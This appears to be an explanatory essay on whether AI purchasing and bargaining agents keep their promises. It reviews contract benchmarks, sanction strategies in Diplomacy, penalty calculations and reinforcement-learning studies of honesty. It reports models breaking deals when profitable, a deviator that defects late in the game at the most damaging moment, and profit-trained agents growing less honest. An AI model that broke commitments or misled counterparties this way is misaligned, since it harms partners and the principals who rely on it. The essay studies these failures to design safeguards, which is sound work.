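The experiment tested obedience to company policy, and no agent inherited a promise that an earlier model had made to someone else. It doesn't show how often a new model would place the old model's order, but it suggests that asking the new model whether it will honor existing promises is a poor test. The company could instead simulate Friday's decision with the new model, including the rival's cheaper offer, and see whether the model places the order. If it doesn't, the company can keep the old model running until the order has gone through, or give the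 order to a strict executor that consults neither model.

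## Contracts, penalties and training

The purchasing agent's company usually runs the filter, the monitor and the executor, so the supplier has to trust the company as well as the agent. The supplier would need to trust them less if a neutral program carried out the promise, if breaking it cost more than keeping it, or if training had made the agent reliable. None of these requires anyone to know what the agent is really planning.

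### Contracts that execute themselves

A self-executing contract works like an executor restricted to the record, except that neither party can change it alone. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested such contracts in CT-Bench, a game for two language-model agents on a board of 16 squares. Each player tries to cross from one corner to the opposite one and gives up a chip of the matching color for every square it enters. Both players start with two green chips, and one also has 14 red chips while the other has 14 blue ones. A player that reaches its goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left; otherwise it earns nothing. Both players can finish alone on 20 of the 80 boards, neither can on another 20, and only the red player can on the remaining 40.

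In the main version, players agree to pay for some of each other's later moves instead of swapping chips directly. For example, one might cover two red squares in return for two blue ones. The deals aren't binding, so when a player reaches a square that its partner promised to cover, the harness prompts the partner to choose whether to pay. Six models were instructed to be selfish, and each played against a copy of itself. Overall, they failed to pay 32% of the time, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

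Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move, in one of three forms:

- In a code-based trading contract, a language model turns the negotiated terms into a list of squares and who pays for each. Once both players accept the list, the game transfers the chips automatically.
- In a natural-language contract, the negotiation itself is the contract. A language model rereads it at every move and decides whether it covers that move.
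- In a points contract, a player promises up to 20 of its final points to its partner if it reaches the goal, and the game transfers them at the end.

| Contract | Joint reward (share of maximum) | Both players finished | Non-binding deals broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| Code-based trading | 89% | 79% | 29% |
| Natural-language trading | 75% | 57% | 33% |
| Points | 78% | 62% | 30% |

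Only the code-based trading contract clearly raised the joint reward. The models still broke non-binding deals about as often as before, so the contract didn't make them more honest. Qwen-3-30B's joint reward rose from 52% to 82% of the maximum, even though it still broke 94% of its non-binding deals. The players made 38% fewer non-binding deals because the contract already covered many of the moves they needed.

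The natural-language contract did worse even though the model interpreting it made only 3 errors in 1,155 approvals. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 46% of games with it, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with the code-based one. The two trading contracts covered about the same number of squares, but players with the natural-language one proposed half as many extra deals. When they turned a deal down, they nearly always said the contract made it unnecessary. They seem to have assumed the contract was complete when it wasn't.

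These models were small or older. All except GPT-4.1 played each board only once per contract type, so differences of two or three points mean little.

A strong partner may also have no reason to sign. On boards where only the blue player needed help, the code-based contract raised that player's score by 68% on average and left the red player's about the same.

### What a contract can't cover

The simplest gap in a contract is a missing term. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, the trading contracts covered about 1.3 squares per player, so players still depended on non-binding deals for the rest. Models also tend to leave out conditions. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026), newer models negotiated catering contracts in ContractSim, a simulator where prices change and ingredients spoil. The models didn't write clauses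 for what would happen if a delivery fell short unless the prompt suggested it.

A contract also can't transfer something that doesn't exist. If a CT-Bench player has no chips left when a transfer is due, the game sets that player's score to zero, but the partner still doesn't get the chip. A program could hold the purchasing company's money and release it when the goods arrive, but it can't manufacture the 500 units, and it needs reliable confirmation that they arrived.

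*Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that the programs agents offer each other as commitments may be impossible to inspect fully, or may change after inspection. A supplier would therefore want the contract to run where the purchasing company can't edit it.

Automating even part of a contract could help a lot if it's the right part. ContractSim's contracts run for 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries, and nothing enforces them. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of games against a supplier that had kept to it, typically by withholding the last payment once it had all the goods. Making the contracts easier to satisfy didn't make the models comply more. A program that held the final payment from the start would have stopped the customer from withholding it, without having to control the deliveries.

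### Punishing broken agreements

When nothing can carry out a promise automatically, other agents can still penalize an agent for breaking it. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied this in Diplomacy with agents that exchange formal contracts instead of English messages. One protocol lets two agents agree not to attack each other next turn, while another lets them agree on the exact move of every unit they control. To choose contracts, the agents simulate what might happen with and without each deal and look for one that benefits both sides.

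The team built several kinds of agent that differ in how they treat a contract after agreeing to it.

| Agent | Behavior | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps every contract | Wins up to 2.5 times as often as agents that can't negotiate |
| Conditional Deviator | Picks its best move on the assumption that its partner will keep the contract | Wins two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators |
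| Binary Negotiator | Keeps contracts, but stops dealing with anyone who breaks one | Greatly reduces the Deviators' advantage |
| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps contracts, but works against anyone who breaks one for the rest of the game | Wins much more often than Deviators when Sanctioning Agents are the majority |
| Learned Deviator | Keeps contracts until breaking one looks profitable and safe | Wins 1.0% to 1.7% more often than the six Sanctioning Agents it plays against |

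A Sanctioning Agent normally chooses the move that gives it the best chance of winning, V_i. After agent j breaks a contract, it instead maximizes V_i − αV_j, where V_j is j's chance of winning and α is set to 1. Suppose one move gives the Sanctioning Agent a 20% chance of winning and the contract-breaker 15%, while another gives them 18% and 8%. The first move scores 5 and the second scores 10, so the Sanctioning Agent picks the second, which lowers its own chance by two percentage points and the contract-breaker's by seven.

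The Learned Deviator, a contract-breaker that adapts to this threat, estimates its immediate gain from breaking a contract and how strongly the others could retaliate. It behaves like a Conditional Deviator only once the gain is above one threshold and the others' ability to retaliate is below another. Kramár and colleagues tuned the two thresholds so that the agent would win as often as possible against six Sanctioning Agents. The resulting agent kept 99.7% of its contracts under one protocol and 99.8% under the other.

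That rate is impressive, but the few breaches came when they were most useful to the Deviator. It first broke a contract on turn 82 on average under the peace protocol, in games that lasted about 101 turns, and it won 53% of the games in which it did so. A purchasing agent with the same strategy might place 300 small orders as promised and then abandon the one large order whose loss could bankrupt the supplier. A supplier should therefore check how an agent behaved when large sums were at stake, as well as its overall rate.

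The defense also depends on agents continuing to punish. Because punishing also hurts the punisher, a Sanctioning Agent could do better by leaving it to others, and Kramár and colleagues found that a population of such agents is nearly, but not fully, stable. In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) suggest that repeated games or a reputation system may be needed as well. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints.

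### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose the purchasing agent can save its company $750 by dropping the supplier and buying from the rival. Let g be this gain, F the penalty, p the chance that the agent pays the penalty if it breaks its promise, and f the chance that it pays by mistake after keeping it. Breaking the promise is worth g − pF on average, and keeping it is worth −fF. The agent does better by keeping its promise if

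F > g / (p − f)

| Chance of a penalty after breaking the promise | Chance of a penalty after keeping it | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $750 |
| 71% | 0% | $1,056 |
| 50% | 0% | $1,500 |
| 50% | 10% | $1,875 |
| 10% | 0% | $7,500 |

The 71% is the recall of the Diplomacy detector that Wongkamjan and colleagues built. Kramár and colleagues' agents could detect every breach, because they could compare each formal contract with a public list of moves. With promises in ordinary English, the penalty has to be larger to make up for undetected breaches. False alarms raise the required penalty further, because an agent that may be penalized even when it keeps its word has less reason to keep it. If an agent were as likely to be penalized for keeping its word as for breaking it, no penalty would be large enough.

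A penalty only works if the agent's company can pay it, which is a reason to collect a deposit in advance. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of games for testing agents' social behavior, includes one where both players deposit 2 points. If both then cooperate, they get 3 points each. A player that breaks the agreement while the other keeps it gets 5 points but loses the deposit, ending up with 3. The deposit is therefore just large enough to cancel the gain, and only if the player is certain to lose it. With an 80% chance of losing it, breaking the agreement would earn 5 − 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 points on average, and the deposit would have to exceed 2.5 points to make cooperating the better choice.

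Some models already weigh the cost of breaking a contract against the cost of completing it. In ContractSim, a supplier running on Claude Opus 5 delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients. It then stopped delivering because it had worked out that losing those payments would cost less than completing the contract.

Losing future cooperation can also serve as the penalty. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a Prisoner's Dilemma that gives each player 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. After each round, there is an 80% chance of another, so a pair plays five rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate can expect 10 points each. A player who defects from the start, and whose partner never cooperates again, can expect 3 + 4 × 1 =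 7. With such a partner, cooperating is the better choice if the chance of another round is above one half.

The models cooperated less than this calculation suggests they should. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models across four games, scoring universal defection as 0% and full cooperation as 100%. The models scored 59% when they played repeatedly with the same partner. When partners changed but could see each other's past behavior, the score was 32%, or 23% if they could also see how past partners had behaved. Under these reputation systems, models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, which weakens the incentive to build a good record. With contracts that made players pay each other depending on their actions, the models scored 80%.

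### Training for honesty and training for profit

Training would be the most convenient solution, because an agent trained to be reliable would keep even promises that nobody can enforce or check. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behavior, to make models less deceptive over whole conversations. In one of its four tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The seller knows the truth about five of the house's features, which the buyer learns about only from the seller.

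A language model estimates what the buyer believes after each of the seller's messages. The measure of deception, called belief misalignment, is how far those beliefs are from the truth. It can therefore detect a misleading hint or omission even if every sentence is true, and it agreed with human judgments better than the existing measures it was compared with. Before special training, models were deceptive in about 26% of their turns. Training with a reward for avoiding deception produced a model that deceived 77.6% less than other instruction-tuned models.

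Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran nearly the opposite experiment on the agents that haggled over groceries. They trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, rewarding only its share of the gains from each deal. The trained buyers lowered prices by 45% of the gap between the buyer's and seller's price limits, and the trained sellers raised them by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. With one method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit.

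The models became less honest as they got better at bargaining. On the judge's scale from 0 to 4, honesty fell by 0.35 points for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers, although nothing in the reward encouraged lying. The buyers' price advantage depended on what they wrote, and almost disappeared when the researchers removed the messages. Training one model to play both roles against itself also didn't produce fair deals. The model closed fewer deals, and the two sides' combined gains fell by up to 14% of what was available.

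The two studies differ in their tasks and measures, so we can't subtract one effect from the other. But they suggest that the choice of reward matters more than the use of reinforcement learning. A company that trains its purchasing agent only to save money may make it less honest than it was before. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found much smaller effects in both directions for a single model, whose rate of deception was 21% before training, 17% to 18% after training for honesty, and 23% to 25% after training for business results.

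### Would trained consistency carry over?

None of these studies trained a model to keep promises. Abdulhai and colleagues' reward concerns what a listener believes about facts such as the size of a house. Even a reward for sincere statements about plans wouldn't cover whether the model later carried out those plans.

The evidence on whether such training generalizes is also mixed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained their bargainers on cheap groceries, then tested them on products in three higher price ranges. The price advantage and the loss of honesty appeared in all three. The effects of training can therefore carry over to other goods, but these tests kept the rules of the game the same.

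Changing how a game is presented can matter more. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes 490 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma written as realistic stories about risks from AI, such as an arms race in autonomous weapons. Models cooperated in 47% of cases on average, but when they were given only the payoffs, without the stories, they defected about 91% of the time. Behavior also varied across the games that Shi and colleagues used, where the same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. A model trained to keep promises in stories about suppliers might similarly stop keeping them when its task is a table of prices.

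Instructions also have a large effect. In ContractSim, telling models not to break contracts first, or telling them they would deal with the same partner again, cut breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. A company that wants a reliable agent can include such instructions, but another company could just as easily leave them out.

A better test would train a model to keep its own promises in a few games, then measure how often it keeps them in games with different rules, including some where breaking a promise is profitable and nobody is checking. The test should also count the checkable promises the model makes, because training could teach it to promise less. Until a model passes such a test, a supplier has little reason to accept training in place of a contract or a deposit.

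### Does keeping promises invite exploitation?

A company might object that an agent that has to keep its word will lose to agents that don't. The Conditional Deviators' wins over Baseline Negotiators support this, as do the payoff gaps in groups that mix models. The result was even more lopsided in CT-Bench when Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen-3-30B on boards where each player needed the other, and let Qwen move first. GPT-4.1 kept 79% of its promises and scored 3.2 points on average, while Qwen kept 6% and scored 51.5.

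The objection is strongest against an agent that keeps its promises whatever its partner does. Sajja and Zimmermann describe a "conditional complier" that follows the contract until it sees the other side break it, then does whatever is best for itself. This program loses nothing as a ContractSim supplier to a customer that never pays, because it stops delivering. Claude Opus 5 lost 19.6 in the same position because it took too long to stop. With cooperative customers, the conditional complier made a profit of 49.0, not far below the 54.7 that GPT-5.6 Sol earned by breaking some of its contracts. If payment was a condition of the promise, refusing to deliver to a customer that hasn't paid doesn't break it.

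An agent that partners can rely on may also get better deals. Kramár and colleagues' Baseline Negotiators won more often than silent agents because they could coordinate their moves. In CT-Bench, two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, which almost never broke a deal, earned the maximum of 70 points each on boards where they needed each other. Two copies of Qwen-3-30B earned 5.8 each. Haiku was probably better at the game in other ways, so its reliability may not explain the whole difference. Against GPT-4.1, Haiku kept all 81 of its promises and earned 60.5 to 63.0 points, while GPT-4.1 kept about three quarters of its promises and earned 70. Haiku probably lost some points by being honest, but it still did about as well as GPT-4.1 did against a copy of itself.

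Binding both sides can help even the player that was exploiting the other. With a code-based contract, Qwen's score when it moved first rose from 51.5 to 65.2, and GPT-4.1's rose from 3.2 to 48.5. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that earned the most. Without any mechanism to support cooperation, this competition nearly eliminated it, leaving the population with 2% of the gains from full cooperation. The population reached 99.9% with payment contracts and 99.2% with repeated play between the same partners, which involves no enforceable agreement.

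A credible commitment can also hurt the agent that makes it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each wants the other to swerve. When Cobben and colleagues added contracts to the prompts of their Chicken scenarios, models often went straight after reading that the other side would swerve, and crashes rose from 6% to 38%. A crash requires both sides to go straight, so these contracts evidently didn't bind anyone to swerve. But even a contract that bound one driver to swerve would have rewarded the other for refusing to sign. Similarly, a purchasing agent that irrevocably promises to buy at any price up to $12 lets the supplier charge the full $12. The agent would do better to commit only after the supplier has committed to a price.
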